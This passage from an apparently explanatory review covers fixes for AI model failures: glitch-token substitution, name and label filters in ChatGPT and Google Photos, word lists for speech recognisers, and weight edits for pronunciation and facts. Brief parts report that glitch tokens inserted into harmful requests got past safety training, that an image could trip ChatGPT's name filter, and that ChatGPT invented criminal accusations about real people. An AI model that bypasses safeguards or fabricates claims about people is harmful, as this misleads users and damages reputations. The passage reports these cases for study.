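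In a further test on sentences with two names, the decoder-only systems never produced a replacement name. Making the replacement in an earlier layer raised four of the five decoder-only systems into the range of the encoder–decoder group on the original measure. But the best layer differed between systems, and no layer the team tried worked for Qwen3-TTS.

### Substituting tokens before the model receives them

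Glitch tokens suit a lookup fix because a developer can find all of them by testing the whole vocabulary. The simplest repair is to stop the tokenizer from producing them. For example, deleting the merge rule for "rastructure" leaves the string in shorter pieces, which the model may handle better.

Tang and colleagues tried deleting the rules in two models, and both got worse overall. In Qwen3.8-27B, the deletion repaired 40.7% of the 29,451 glitch tokens (about 12,000) but broke about 14,200 tokens that had worked before, so the share of failing tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it repaired 36.8% of the glitch tokens, but the share of failing tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

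Deleting the rule for "rastructure" also damages "infrastructure", because the tokenizer can no longer build the longer word. The word then reaches the model as three pieces, and the model fails the tests on it. Such losses add up quickly because Qwen3.8-27B has about seven normal tokens for every glitch token. A repair that fixes 41% of the glitch tokens therefore does net harm if it breaks more than 5.5% of the normal ones, and deleting the rules broke 6.5%.

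Tang and colleagues' own method, GlitchPatch, edits the tokenizer's output without changing the merging rules or the model. The tokenizer turns the text into a list of token numbers as usual. If the list contains a known glitch token, the program replaces it with several normal tokens that spell the same string. "Infrastructure" is still encoded as one token, because "rastructure" was only a step in making it and does not appear in the finished list.

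Choosing the replacement is the difficult part. An eleven-letter string like "rastructure" can be split in 1,024 ways, counting the unsplit string. A split qualifies only if every piece is a normal token, and a replacement may add at most eight tokens. To find candidates, the program treats each position in the string as a point and links two points whenever a normal token covers the text between them. Each route from the beginning of the string to the end is a candidate.

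Testing every candidate on the model would take too long, so the program first ranks them with a cheap estimate. For a candidate $p$ made of the pieces $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the score is

$$J(p) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} f(v_j) + 0.5 \sum_{j=2}^{k} f(v_{j-1}, v_j) + 0.02\,\Delta(p),$$

where $f(v)$ is the share of three test prompts on which the piece $v$ fails, $f(u,v)$ is the same for two neighbouring pieces together, and $\Delta(p)$ is the number of tokens added. Lower is better. The term for neighbours is there because two pieces that work separately can fail side by side. Without it, the share of glitch tokens repaired in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5% to 81.7%.

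The eight candidates with the lowest scores then go through tests on the model itself. Each has to pass one prompt for repeating the string, one for spelling it and one for counting its characters. Twelve more prompts, such as spelling the string backwards or picking it out of a list, measure how much the replacement helps:

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}.$$

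Here $m_+$ is the number of the twelve prompts that the model passes with the original token, $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number that it fails with the original but passes with the replacement, and $N_{\text{reg}}$ is the number that it passes with the original but fails with the replacement. The program picks the candidate with the highest $U$, provided that $U$ exceeds 0.05.

The formula penalises regressions heavily. Suppose the model passes four of the prompts with the original token, and a replacement that adds two tokens fixes six others and breaks none. Then $U$ is 0.495, well above the threshold. If the replacement also breaks one of the four, $U$ drops to −0.005 and the program rejects it, even though it still fixes six prompts.

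Finally, the winner has to pass four prompts that were not used to choose it. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token and does not try the runner-up, because if it kept trying candidates, one would eventually pass by chance. Replacements that pass go into a substitution table, and looking them up adds less than 0.1% to the average response time.

Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens on average and cut the share of the vocabulary that fails from 14.9% to 2.3%. The best of three rival methods, all of which intervene inside the model, repaired 70.7%. Most of the gain comes from choosing a replacement for each token separately. When Tang and colleagues instead applied one rule to every glitch token, splitting it into the two pieces that the tokenizer had merged, they repaired only 38–44%. Knowing the right split for one token evidently helps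 little in finding the right split for another, so the entries do not transfer between tokens.

In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no possible replacement because they are single bytes or other short units that no combination of normal tokens can spell. Another 7.5% had candidate replacements but stayed unrepaired, mostly because none of the candidates helped enough.

Tang and colleagues report no regressions among normal tokens. This follows from the design, because normal tokens are never in the table and so reach the model unchanged. Substitutions can still make an answer worse, though this was rare. In four general benchmarks, 489 questions contained a token that triggered a substitution. The model's answer changed from wrong to right on five of them and from right to wrong on two.

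The benefit is also smaller in realistic tasks than in the tests of single tokens. Tang and colleagues also ran their three practical tasks with the substitution table in place, including on tokens that it did not cover:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a name that contains the token | 43.7% | 69.3% |
| Copying a sentence that contains it | 39.5% | 65.7% |
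| Completing code that uses it as an identifier | 52.6% | 68.3% |
| Mean | 45.2% | 67.8% |

So a repair that fixed about 85% of the tokens removed only about 41% of the errors. Unrepaired tokens explain part of the shortfall, but if accuracy on those stayed at 45.2%, accuracy on the repaired ones was still only about 72%. Some of the remaining errors may be unrelated to glitch tokens, since models also make mistakes on ordinary names and code. That explanation is less convincing for copying a sentence of 15–25 tokens, which is normally easy for language models but still went wrong a third of the time. Apparently a model can repeat, spell and count a string on its own and still fail to use it in a sentence.

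The table had one useful side effect. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, three models gave unsafe answers 23.4% of the time without the table and 6.1% with it. The search had never tested for this, so in that respect the fix carried over to a new task.

A substitution table is valid for one version of one model. Tang and colleagues advise rebuilding it after any fine-tuning or change of vocabulary, which takes about 20 minutes to two hours on eight data-centre graphics processors. If the vocabulary changes, the old token numbers may stand for different strings, and an outdated table could corrupt the text. If only the weights change, the replacements still spell the right strings, but nobody has checked that the new model handles them better than the originals. A pronunciation entry lasts longer than a GlitchPatch entry because it records how a family says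 its name, which stays true when a company switches to a new voice.

### Filters on names and labels

Lookup can also block an output without supplying a better one. In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would start an answer, stop when it reached the name, and display a message that it was unable to produce a response. Users soon found a few other names that had the same effect, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. The names caused no problems when developers used OpenAI's models through its API, so the block was evidently a filter in the ChatGPT product rather than something the model had learned.

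ChatGPT had invented accusations against at least two of the people named. It had said that Hood, an Australian mayor, was convicted in a bribery case in which he had been the whistleblower, and Hood had threatened to sue. It had also made up a harassment allegation against Turley, an American law professor, and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and restored the name within days. It gave no comparable explanation for the other names.

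Such a filter matches a string of letters, so it affects everyone with the same name. A teacher with a pupil called Brian Hood could not have used ChatGPT to write the pupil's report, and a law student could not have used it to summarise Turley's published work. The filter also let strangers interfere with ChatGPT's answers. Riley Goodside, a specialist in prompting language models, showed that "David Mayer" in barely legible type inside an image could cut off a response.

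The model still tended to invent facts about people it had only limited information on. Blocking the name "Brian Hood" leaves the false story in the model, which could still generate it about "the mayor" without giving a name. The block also protects only people whose names are on the list. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. His name had not been on the list, presumably because nobody had complained about it before.

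The name "David Mayer" has worked in ChatGPT since December 2024. It is less clear whether the other names work now, because OpenAI published no list and the 2024 tests are weak evidence about the current ChatGPT.

The other well-known filter has lasted much longer. In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, which sorts users' pictures by what they show, had filed photographs of him and a friend, both of whom are Black, under "Gorillas". Google apologised, removed the label and said it would also work on recognising dark-skinned faces better. Former employees later told The New York Times that the training data had contained too few pictures of Black people, so this was a failure on rare inputs.

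Removing the label prevented that particular insult, but it also stopped people from finding their photographs of real gorillas. In January 2018 the magazine Wired tested the app with about 40,000 images. A search for pandas worked, but searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" gave no results, and Google confirmed that it had blocked those words. In May 2023 The New York Times found that Google Photos still could not find gorillas or most other primates, and that Apple's photo app had the same gap. Google said the benefit of such searches did not outweigh the risk of harm.

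That judgment is defensible, because retraining can make a classifier less likely to mistake a person for an ape, but only the filter can guarantee that nobody sees the label. If, to use invented numbers, people uploaded a billion pictures of people a week and an improved classifier made this mistake once in ten million pictures, it would still produce 100 such labels every week. The only benefit of allowing the label would be that users could find their zoo photos more easily.

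But the block also means the label never appears, so users cannot report a wrong one and outsiders cannot measure how often the classifier would still make the mistake. Google has since added a search to the app that uses its Gemini models, and it is unclear whether the block applies there too.

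## Word lists given to speech recognisers

A speech recogniser starts from audio, so a lookup fix has no spelling to match until the recogniser has chosen one. Contextual biasing avoids this by giving the recogniser a list of words, such as a company's staff directory, to favour while it transcribes. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) traces the technique to a production recogniser from 2015. It also describes over-biasing, a fault developers have known about from the start, in which the recogniser writes a listed word that nobody said.

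To measure both the benefit and the harm of a word list, researchers calculate one word error rate for the listed words and another for the rest of the transcript. If a recogniser gets 10 of 100 listed words and 18 of 900 other words wrong, the two rates are 10% and 2%, and the overall rate is 2.8%.

### How a list changes the next word

A recogniser builds its transcript one token at a time and keeps several candidate transcripts, each scored by the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. The simplest method adds a fixed bonus to a candidate's score for each token that continues a listed word, and subtracts those bonuses if the candidate departs from the word before completing it.

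In the invented example of the lecture on animal behaviour, the recogniser gave "Lawrence" 93% and "Lorenz" 7%, which are scores of −0.07 and −2.66. Suppose "Lorenz" is on the list and consists of two tokens, "Lor" and "enz". A bonus of 1 per token raises its score to −0.66, which is still lower than the score for "Lawrence". A bonus of 1.5 raises it to 0.34, and the recogniser writes "Lorenz".

The size of the bonus matters a good deal. Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Neural Model for Contextual Biasing Score Learning and Filtering*, tried a range of values on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, with 1,000 irrelevant words on each list. On the harder of two development sets they found:

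| Bonus per token | Error on listed words | Error on other words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 4.8% |
| 7 | 5.4% | 5.6% |

The list does almost no harm with a bonus of up to 5. Above 5, the recogniser starts to write listed words in place of ordinary ones, and the overall error rate rises again.

A bonus can help a word only if the word's first token is already among the candidates. Newer methods train extra network parts to compare the audio with the list directly. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, tested two such methods on Whisper. In both, an encoder network turns each entry into a series of vectors and averages them into one. It processes each entry separately, so the order of the list doesn't matter.

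Their extra-token method then treats each entry as one more token in the recogniser's vocabulary. If $o$ is the recogniser's internal state at some point in the transcript and $z_l$ the summary vector of entry $l$, the entry's score is

$$s_l = \frac{(W_1 o)\cdot(W_2 z_l)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned and $d$ is the length of the vectors being compared. The recogniser puts these scores beside those of its ordinary tokens and converts them all into probabilities together, by raising $e$ to each score and dividing by the total. With invented scores, the step that decides between "Lawrence" and "Lorenz" might look like this:

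| Candidate | Score | Probability without list | Probability with list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lawrence" | 5.0 | 93% | 18% |
| "Lor", the start of "Lorenz" | 2.4 | 7% | 1% |
| Listed entry "Lorenz" | 6.5 | – | 81% |
| Listed entry "Tinbergen" | 0.5 | – | 0.2% |

The recogniser chooses the listed entry and writes the whole name at once. The probabilities must add up to 100%, so giving more to listed entries leaves less for unlisted words.

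The extra-layer method changes the recogniser's internal state instead. Each added layer picks the entry that best matches the current state and passes on information about its spelling. If it picks a dummy entry meaning "none of these", it adds nothing. Many earlier designs took a weighted average of all the entries. With a long list, that average includes a lot of irrelevant information, as Gu, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing the Robustness of Contextual ASR to Varying Biasing Information Volumes*.

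Huber and Waibel trained only the parts added to Whisper. The word lists changed at every training step and consisted mostly of irrelevant words, so the added parts had to learn how spellings relate to sounds rather than memorise particular names.

### Putting the list in a prompt

A speech language model takes in audio and text together, so a user can type the list into the prompt. The same layers process the instructions, the list and the audio, with no separate score for each entry and no dummy entry. How well the model uses the list depends on its training.

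Prompts are more flexible than word lists because they can also supply context. Huber and Waibel give the example of a prompt that mentions the Pacific Rim, which can lead a model to write "Far East" instead of the similar-sounding "forest". But they also found that models did better on words near the beginning of the prompt, so they sorted every list alphabetically to keep the comparison fair.

Some models make more errors when a user supplies a list. In *SALMONN-2*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave lists of 100 words to an open model, Audio Flamingo 3, and its overall error rate rose from 9.3% to 19.8%. With lists of the same length, their own model, trained to use lists, cut its error rate on listed words from 15.4% to 8.8%. *RLBR* (2026) likewise attributes one model's trouble with long lists to a lack of suitable training. In that paper, reinforcement learning led to 28–44% fewer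 errors on listed words than ordinary fine-tuning on lists.

### Testing both kinds of list

Huber and Waibel compared their two methods with three speech language models on several collections of recordings. The largest, Yodas, consists of 47.8 hours of speech from YouTube. Its 1,360 rare words each occur at least four times, but in only one video. The lists contained either just the rare words in the sentence being transcribed or those words plus 250 others, drawn at random from the rare words elsewhere in the collection. Error rates on the rare words were:

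| System | No list | Right words only | Right words plus 250 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, extra tokens | 48.1% | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Whisper, extra layers | 48.1% | 16.9% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 56.8% | 24.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 51.6% | 5.1% | 27.0% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 60.2% | 4.2% | 27.9% |

The middle column is a best case, because nobody knows in advance exactly which rare words a sentence will contain. The last column is closer to real use, and the extra-token method performs far better there. Its error rate on other words stayed at about 4.9% throughout.

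The advantage does not hold for every kind of speech. On the easier LibriSpeech recordings, Qwen3-Omni had an error rate of 3.8% on rare words when the list also contained 250 other words, compared with 4.7% for the extra-token method. Qwen3-Omni also had a much lower error rate before either model was given a list, at 11.7% compared with Whisper's 23.3%.

### When the spoken word is not on the list

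A lexicon entry for "Benigni" leaves other names alone, but a recogniser's list competes with every word it does not contain. Huber and Waibel measured this by leaving out the rare words that people actually said and listing only others. On Earnings-21, a set of recordings of companies' earnings calls, the error rates on the missing rare words were:

| Other words on the list | Whisper, extra tokens | Whisper, extra layers | Qwen3-ASR |
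|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.7% | 18.7% | 21.6% |
| 10 | 19.9% | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 25.6% | 20.0% | 25.3% |
| 250 | 29.0% | 22.0% | 20.0% |

With the extra-token method, 250 irrelevant words raised the error rate by more than half, so a list can harm rare words that are not on it. Some of the rise could be noise, since Qwen3-ASR's figures go up and down by several points on this fairly small test. But the extra-token method's error rate rises steadily as the list grows, which would be unlikely by chance.

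This may happen because a listed name takes probability away from the correct token during decoding. Suppose a speaker says "Benigni", which is not listed, and the recogniser gives the correct first token a score of 4. If all the alternatives together are equivalent to a score of 3, the correct token has a probability of 73%. Adding the listed name "Bernini" with a score of 4.5 lowers that to 33% and gives "Bernini" 55%, so the recogniser writes "Bernini".

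Outright replacement probably explains only some of the extra errors. Huber and Waibel attribute most of them to insertions, where the recogniser adds a listed word to the transcript. If the rate for rare words includes some of these insertions, fewer than one in ten rare words went from right to wrong. The error rate for the extra-token method also rose less on other datasets, from 48.1% to 52.0% on Yodas and by about two points on the two LibriSpeech sets.

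Whether a list is worthwhile depends on how many of the rare words it contains. On Earnings-21, the extra-token method with 250 irrelevant words had an error rate of 11.2% when the spoken rare words were also listed and 29.0% when they were not. If a share $c$ of sentences have their rare words on the list, the average error rate is roughly $11.2c + 29.0(1-c)$, which is below the original 18.7% only if $c$ is more than about 58%. The same calculation gives a threshold of 32% for the extra-layer method. On Yodas, where Whisper did badly without a list, the threshold for the extra-token method is only about 9%.

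Training on some unhelpful lists can reduce over-biasing. Yang and colleagues removed each correct word from its list with 10% probability, and gave sentences without rare words a list of only irrelevant words. Ren, Shi and Li (2025), in *Lightweight Prompt Biasing for Contextualized End-to-End ASR Systems*, trained a recogniser with special tokens that mark whether the audio contains anything from the list. Without these tokens, a list raised the overall error rate on food orders from 10.1% to 19.2%. When the list included coffee, milk and chocolate, the recogniser without the tokens transcribed an order for toffee almond hot cocoas as "coffee coffee milk hot cocoa no no no no".

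With the special tokens, the recogniser had an error rate of 9.5% when given a list. This improved version still transcribed the same order as "toffee almond milk". Ren and colleagues count the "milk" as a success, but the word is not in their reference transcript.

### When spelling and sound disagree

A recogniser can get a word wrong even when it is on the list, because it has to connect the word's spelling with what the speaker said. Huber and Waibel (2025), in *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition*, give the example of Lottia, a genus of sea snails. With "Lottia" on the list, an extra-token recogniser wrote "Lodea" in one sentence and "Latia" in another.

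Replacing "Lodea" with "Lottia" in the finished transcript does not correct "Latia". Huber and Waibel instead added the wrong transcription, "Lodea", to the list and linked it to the right one, "Lottia". The recogniser compares the audio with the summary vector of "Lodea" and writes "Lottia" if that entry matches best. This can also correct an utterance that the recogniser would otherwise have spelled "Latia", provided it sounds more like "Lodea" than like anything else.

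They tested this on 94 words from Yodas that their recogniser had got wrong in at least two sentences despite having them on the list. The corrections always came from other sentences, so the test measures context transfer:

| Method, with at most one correction per word | Error on listed words |
|---|---|
| Ordinary list | 82.8% |
| Replacement in the finished transcript | 46.2% |
| Wrong transcription added to the list | 30.6% |
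| Both | 24.5% |

The error rate on other words stayed at about 6%. Huber and Waibel chose words that the recogniser had got wrong, which is why the starting error rate on those words is so high. Such words are a minority, and Huber and Waibel found only five in Earnings-21 that the recogniser got wrong twice.

The remedy needs a person to notice and correct the first error. Huber and Waibel tried generating the corrections automatically, but results did not improve. The remedy also cannot help when the recogniser leaves the word out, and it is risky when the wrong transcription is itself a common word. One of Huber and Waibel's corrections turned "PayPal" into "PIPOW", the name of a framework, which would cause errors in a meeting about payments. They suggest keeping such entries only for the current session.

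Another approach is to collect likely wrong transcriptions before anyone uses the system. In *Zero-shot Context Biasing with Trie-based Decoding using Synthetic Multi-Pronunciation*, Liu, Peng and Chng (2025) used three speech synthesisers to produce 18 recordings of each difficult word, in different voices, and transcribed them with Whisper. They then gave the usual bonus to both the correct spelling and each spelling Whisper produced, and converted any variant in the final transcript back to the correct word.

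Most of the improvement came from the list itself. On the easier LibriSpeech test set, with 1,000 irrelevant words on each list, an ordinary list cut error on listed words from 9.86% to 6.11%, and adding synthetic spellings cut it further to 5.66%. The synthetic spellings need screening, because using all of them raised error on other words from about 2% to 21%. Liu and colleagues solved this by keeping only spellings with at least three syllables and the same number of syllables as the original, but that rule leaves out short names such as Seitz.

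Yang and colleagues avoid spelling variants by adding a synthetic recording of each listed word to the prompt. For lists of 100 words, this reduced their model's error on listed words from 8.8% to 8.0%. The benefit depends on the synthesiser pronouncing the word as the speaker does, and synthesisers have trouble with rare names too.

### Shortening the list

Irrelevant entries cause errors, so a program can filter the list for each recording. Huber and Waibel used Qwen3-Omni to check whether each listed word occurred in the audio. On Yodas, it kept 94% of the words that did occur and very few of the others. With 250 irrelevant words on the original list, filtering reduced the error on rare words from 48.3% to 25.7% for Qwen3-ASR and from 27.9% to 8.7% for VibeVoice-ASR. The extra-token method had a lower error, 6.7%, without any filter.

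The filter takes a lot of computation because it checks every pair of recording and word separately. For the 6,363 Yodas recordings, with about 251 words each, a model with 30 billion parameters has to make 1.6 million checks. The filter also removed 6% of the correct words, so the list could no longer help the recogniser with them.

Ren and colleagues filtered the list with the recogniser itself, which requires one pass through its fairly small decoder per entry. Adding about 1,800 irrelevant entries to a perfect list raised the error on the names and terms of interest from 1.80% to 5.61%. Filtering lowered it to 4.95%, recovering only about a sixth of the loss. Huang and Wang trained an additional network that discards more than 99% of a 2,000-entry list. In their tests, accuracy was about the same as with a well-chosen bonus and no filter, so the main gain was less computation during the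 search.

For very long lists, *BR-ASR* (Gong, Lv and colleagues, 2025) converts the audio and all the entries into vectors and keeps only the 50 or so entries closest to the audio. Without this step, a prompted model's error rate on listed words rose from 6.4% with 100 entries to 39.1% with 500. The step held the rate to 7.1% with 2,000 entries. Searching 200,000 entries took 20 milliseconds on a graphics processor and half a second on a single CPU thread.

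The entries that pass such a filter tend to sound alike, which makes the final choice harder. Gong and colleagues had to train their filter specifically to separate similar-sounding words. This problem can remain even when the list is short and complete. In *Sorry, I Didn’t Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) gave models all 29 possible street names in the prompt, and the models averaged only 76% accuracy.

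### New lists and unlisted words

Contextual biasing generalises to new words, so a developer can replace the whole list without retraining. Huber and Waibel trained the parts they added on short recordings by volunteers, and the same parts then worked with rare words from YouTube videos and earnings calls. The network learned to match spellings to sounds, and this applies even to names that did not exist when training ended. Recognition of a listed name also transfers well to new sentences and voices, as long as the recogniser can connect the speaker's pronunciation with the spelling.

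The list does not generalise to related names, so "Mascagni" still needs its own entry when "Benigni" is listed. When only irrelevant words were listed, neither Whisper method made appreciably fewer errors on the missing rare words than without a list, and they usually made more. Qwen3-Omni's error rate on the missing words did fall on Earnings-21, from 30.8% to 26.3% with 250 irrelevant words. But its error rate on ordinary words also fell by about four points, so the longer prompt had probably improved its transcription in general.

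Some fixes that start from a word list lack even the first kind of generalisation. *LLM-based Generative Error Correction for Rare Words with Synthetic Data* fine-tunes a language model to correct finished transcripts, using 28 synthetic recordings of each listed word. In a test on synthetic speech from Japanese medical reports, the share of rare words transcribed correctly rose from 27.6% to 87.4%. But because the listed words are part of the training data, a hospital that adopts a new drug would have to generate more recordings and retrain the model. With contextual biasing, it would only have to add the drug's name to the list.

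## Editing a model's weights for one case

Contextual biasing needs its list every time the recogniser runs, and splicing a respelled word into a synthesiser mostly fails on decoder-only systems. A weight edit avoids both limits by building the correction into the model. Researchers developed such edits to correct facts in language models, and in January 2026 Singh and colleagues applied one to pronunciation in a method called SonoEdit.

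### A layer as a store of keys and values

Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Part of each layer works somewhat like a lookup table. It converts the token's vector into another vector $k$, the key, and multiplies the key by a matrix of weights $W$. The layer then adds the result $Wk$, the value, to the token's vector. For the last token of "Benigni", the value might encode that "gn" has a hard g.

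Here all keys pass through the same matrix $W$, so a change to $W$ that corrects "Benigni" can alter the value for any other input. A lexicon avoids this problem because it has a separate entry for every name.

Suppose the developer knows a value $v$ that would make the model pronounce the name correctly. (In practice, a program finds $v$ by adjusting the layer's output until the model produces the right sound.) The missing correction is $v - Wk$. The edit $\Delta W$ has to supply it for the name and do nothing to any ordinary input $x$:

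$$(W + \Delta W)k = v, \qquad \Delta W x = 0.$$

The simplest candidate is $\Delta W = (v - Wk)\,a^\top$, where the developer chooses the vector $a$. Every input $q$ then receives the same correction, $v - Wk$, multiplied by the number $a^\top q$. That number has to be 1 for the name and 0 for ordinary inputs.

To get the zeros, the developer collects the keys of many ordinary inputs and builds a matrix $P$ that removes every direction those keys use. $Pk$ is then the part of the name's key that ordinary inputs lack. Choosing $a = Pk/(k^\top Pk)$ gives the edit

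$$\Delta W = \frac{(v - Wk)(Pk)^\top}{k^\top P k}.$$

Multiplying this by $k$ gives exactly $v - Wk$, because $(Pk)^\top k = k^\top Pk$. Multiplying it by an ordinary input gives zero, because $(Pk)^\top x = k^\top Px$ and $Px = 0$. Any other input $q$ receives a share of the correction equal to

$$s(q) = \frac{k^\top P q}{k^\top P k}.$$

### What an unpatched name receives

Take keys with only two dimensions. Ordinary inputs lie along $(1,0)$, so $P$ sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the second. The patched name has the key $(3,4)$, so $Pk = (0,4)$ and $k^\top Pk = 16$. An unpatched name with the key $(1,2)$ receives $(0 \times 1 + 4 \times 2)/16$, or half of the correction. The last column gives the shares for an edit without the projection, where $a$ is simply $k/(k^\top k)$:

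| Input | Key | Share with projection | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched name | (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary input | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.12 |
| Unpatched name | (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Another unpatched name | (2, −1) | −0.25 | 0.08 |

The projection fully protects the ordinary input but not other rare names. In this example, it increases their shares and pushes the last name in the opposite direction.

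An edit that corrects one name can partly carry over to others, where it can help or harm. Suppose the full correction raises the score of "ny" against the hard g by 3 points, enough to overturn the hard g's lead of 2 in "Benigni", and another name receives half of that, 1.5 points. If that name is "Mascagni", the edit also fixes it if the hard g leads by 1, but not if it leads by 2. If the name is "Agnew", where the hard g is right, the edit causes a regression if the hard g leads by 1, but does no harm if it leads by 2.

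The outcome depends on what the model's keys represent. If the part of the key that ordinary inputs lack mainly represents Italian origin, "Mascagni" gets a large share and "Agnew" a small one, as the developer wants. If it mainly represents the letters "gn", both get a large share.

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so two unrelated keys are nearly at right angles. With 1,000 directions free of ordinary inputs, a random key of the same length would typically receive about 3% of the correction. Large shares should therefore go mainly to names whose keys resemble the patched name's key, unless that key lies almost entirely in the directions used by ordinary inputs. If the patched name's key were $(3, 0.4)$, the edit would have to magnify the small second coordinate, and the unpatched name at $(1,2)$ would receive five times the patched name's correction.

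The projection also makes harm harder to notice. It protects the kinds of input used to compute $P$, which include few rare names. A regression test on ordinary speech would pass even if the edit had made the model fail on a dozen other surnames.

### SonoEdit on 300 mispronounced names

Singh and colleagues tested SonoEdit on Orpheus-TTS, a speech synthesiser built on a 3-billion-parameter language model. To decide which layers to edit, they added noise to the input, restored one layer at a time to its state from a clean run, and measured how far the probability of the right sound recovered. Layers 15–21 of 28 mattered most. Editing these layers left an error rate of 2.8% on the target words, compared with 41.2% for edits to the first seven layers.

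The targets were the team's 300 often-mispronounced proper nouns, 50 in each of six languages, and each appeared in ten sentences. The comparison included full fine-tuning, LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model) and ROME, an older editing method without the projection:

| Method | Error on target words | Error on other speech | Similarity to original voice | Naturalness (out of 5) |
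|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 86.4% | 3.12% | 1.00 | 4.21 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.1% | 18.45% | 0.82 | 3.45 |
| LoRA | 4.5% | 5.12% | 0.91 | 3.98 |
| ROME | 8.2% | 12.30% | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| SonoEdit | 2.8% | 3.15% | 0.99 | 4.18 |

Full fine-tuning corrected slightly more of the target words but made the synthesiser mumble and mispronounce common words. SonoEdit left other speech almost unchanged, mostly because of the projection. Without the projection, error on the target words was 2.5%, but error on other speech rose to 9.84%.

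Human raters judged 91% of the target words correct after the edit. In a test that Singh and colleagues label out-of-distribution, the figure was 88%, up from 38% before the edit. This test used the same words in new contexts, so it is good evidence that the fix transfers across contexts, but it doesn't show how the edit affects other names. The formula predicts that some unedited names would also change, for better or worse. Singh and colleagues could have measured this by editing 25 of the 50 names in each language and testing the other 25.

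The automatic error rate and the human ratings differ both before and after the edit. Before the edit, the error rate on target words was 86.4%, yet raters judged 42% of the words correct, which leaves at most 58% wrong. Part of this gap could come from the recogniser, which may write one name as two wrong words or miss a name that was pronounced correctly. After the edit, the error rate was 2.8%, but raters rejected 9% of the words. To explain both gaps, the automatic measure would have to overcount errors in the original speech and undercount them in the edited speech. That is possible, but the 91% of words that human listeners accepted is the safer figure for the result.

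Three of the five authors work for Smallest AI, a speech company, so an independent replication would be useful. Singh and colleagues also leave open whether the method can handle large batches of edits, which might use up the free directions. The two-dimensional example has only one free direction, and a single edit uses it up. If the name at $(1,2)$ needs a different correction from the half it already receives, no further edit can provide it without changing the results for either the patched name or the ordinary inputs. A real layer has far more free directions, but a navigation company might want to correct tens of thousands of names.

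### Editing facts in language models

Factual editing has a longer record, including tests with thousands of edits. ROME (2022) builds on the finding that a few middle layers matter most when a model recalls a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It derives a key from the subject's last token and changes the value stored for that key. MEMIT (2023) makes many edits at once, spreading them over several layers. AlphaEdit (2024) added a term that protects earlier edits and the projection that SonoEdit later borrowed.

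*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated AlphaEdit's main experiments. It made 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, using a benchmark of deliberately false facts. An edit passed if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Of the edits, 99.3% passed, and 93.4% also passed on paraphrases of the prompt, close to the original results.

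However, the share of facts about similar subjects that the model still got right fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. This resembles what happens to the unpatched name at $(1,2)$, because similar subjects have similar keys, and a correction meant for one is partly applied to the others.

The method also depends on the model's design. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B but reached only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma-2, where choosing between the two answers at random would give about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that in Gemma-2, a step after the edited layer rescales its output, so the correction is no longer the size the formula assumes.

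### Testing edits as people would use them

Comparing two probabilities doesn't show what the model will write. Other common tests check the written answer but give the model a lot of help. In teacher forcing, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer at every step. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model begins with "Albert", the tester replaces that with "Wilhelm" and checks whether "Conrad" comes next. The tester also stops the model once its output is as long as the correct answer.

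Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed this help. They used questions from ordinary question-answering collections that the models had got wrong, and made one edit at a time. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on one model, compared with about 96% in the usual tests. To find the cause, the team changed the test step by step. For ROME on Llama-3-8B the success rates were:

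| How the answer is produced and scored | Question alone | Question with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tester supplies earlier tokens, partial matches count | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Model continues from its own tokens, partial matches count | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| Same, but a language model judges the whole answer | 95.4% | 78.3% |
| Same judge, and the model decides when to stop | 47.8% | 55.6% |

Most of the drop comes from the last step. The edited model often gave the right answer, then repeated the name or added something false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". An application that displayed only the first few words would avoid some of these failures. The 38.5% figure therefore understates how often the edits stored the new answer, but it is a fair estimate of how often a user would get a usable reply.

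Many editing researchers have accepted the criticism. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure because teacher forcing overestimates what an edited model can do.

The stricter tests give much lower figures for paraphrases as well. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, made 3,000 edits per model and let the models generate answers freely. On the same false-fact benchmark that Suresh and Hariharan used, AlphaEdit got 94.3% of the original prompts right on Llama-3-8B, but only 39.9% of the altered prompts. These figures come from a larger number of edits, and the altered prompts put irrelevant text in front of the question, which is harder than rewording it. On a second benchmark, ZsRE, whose altered prompts are real paraphrases, the results varied enormously between models:

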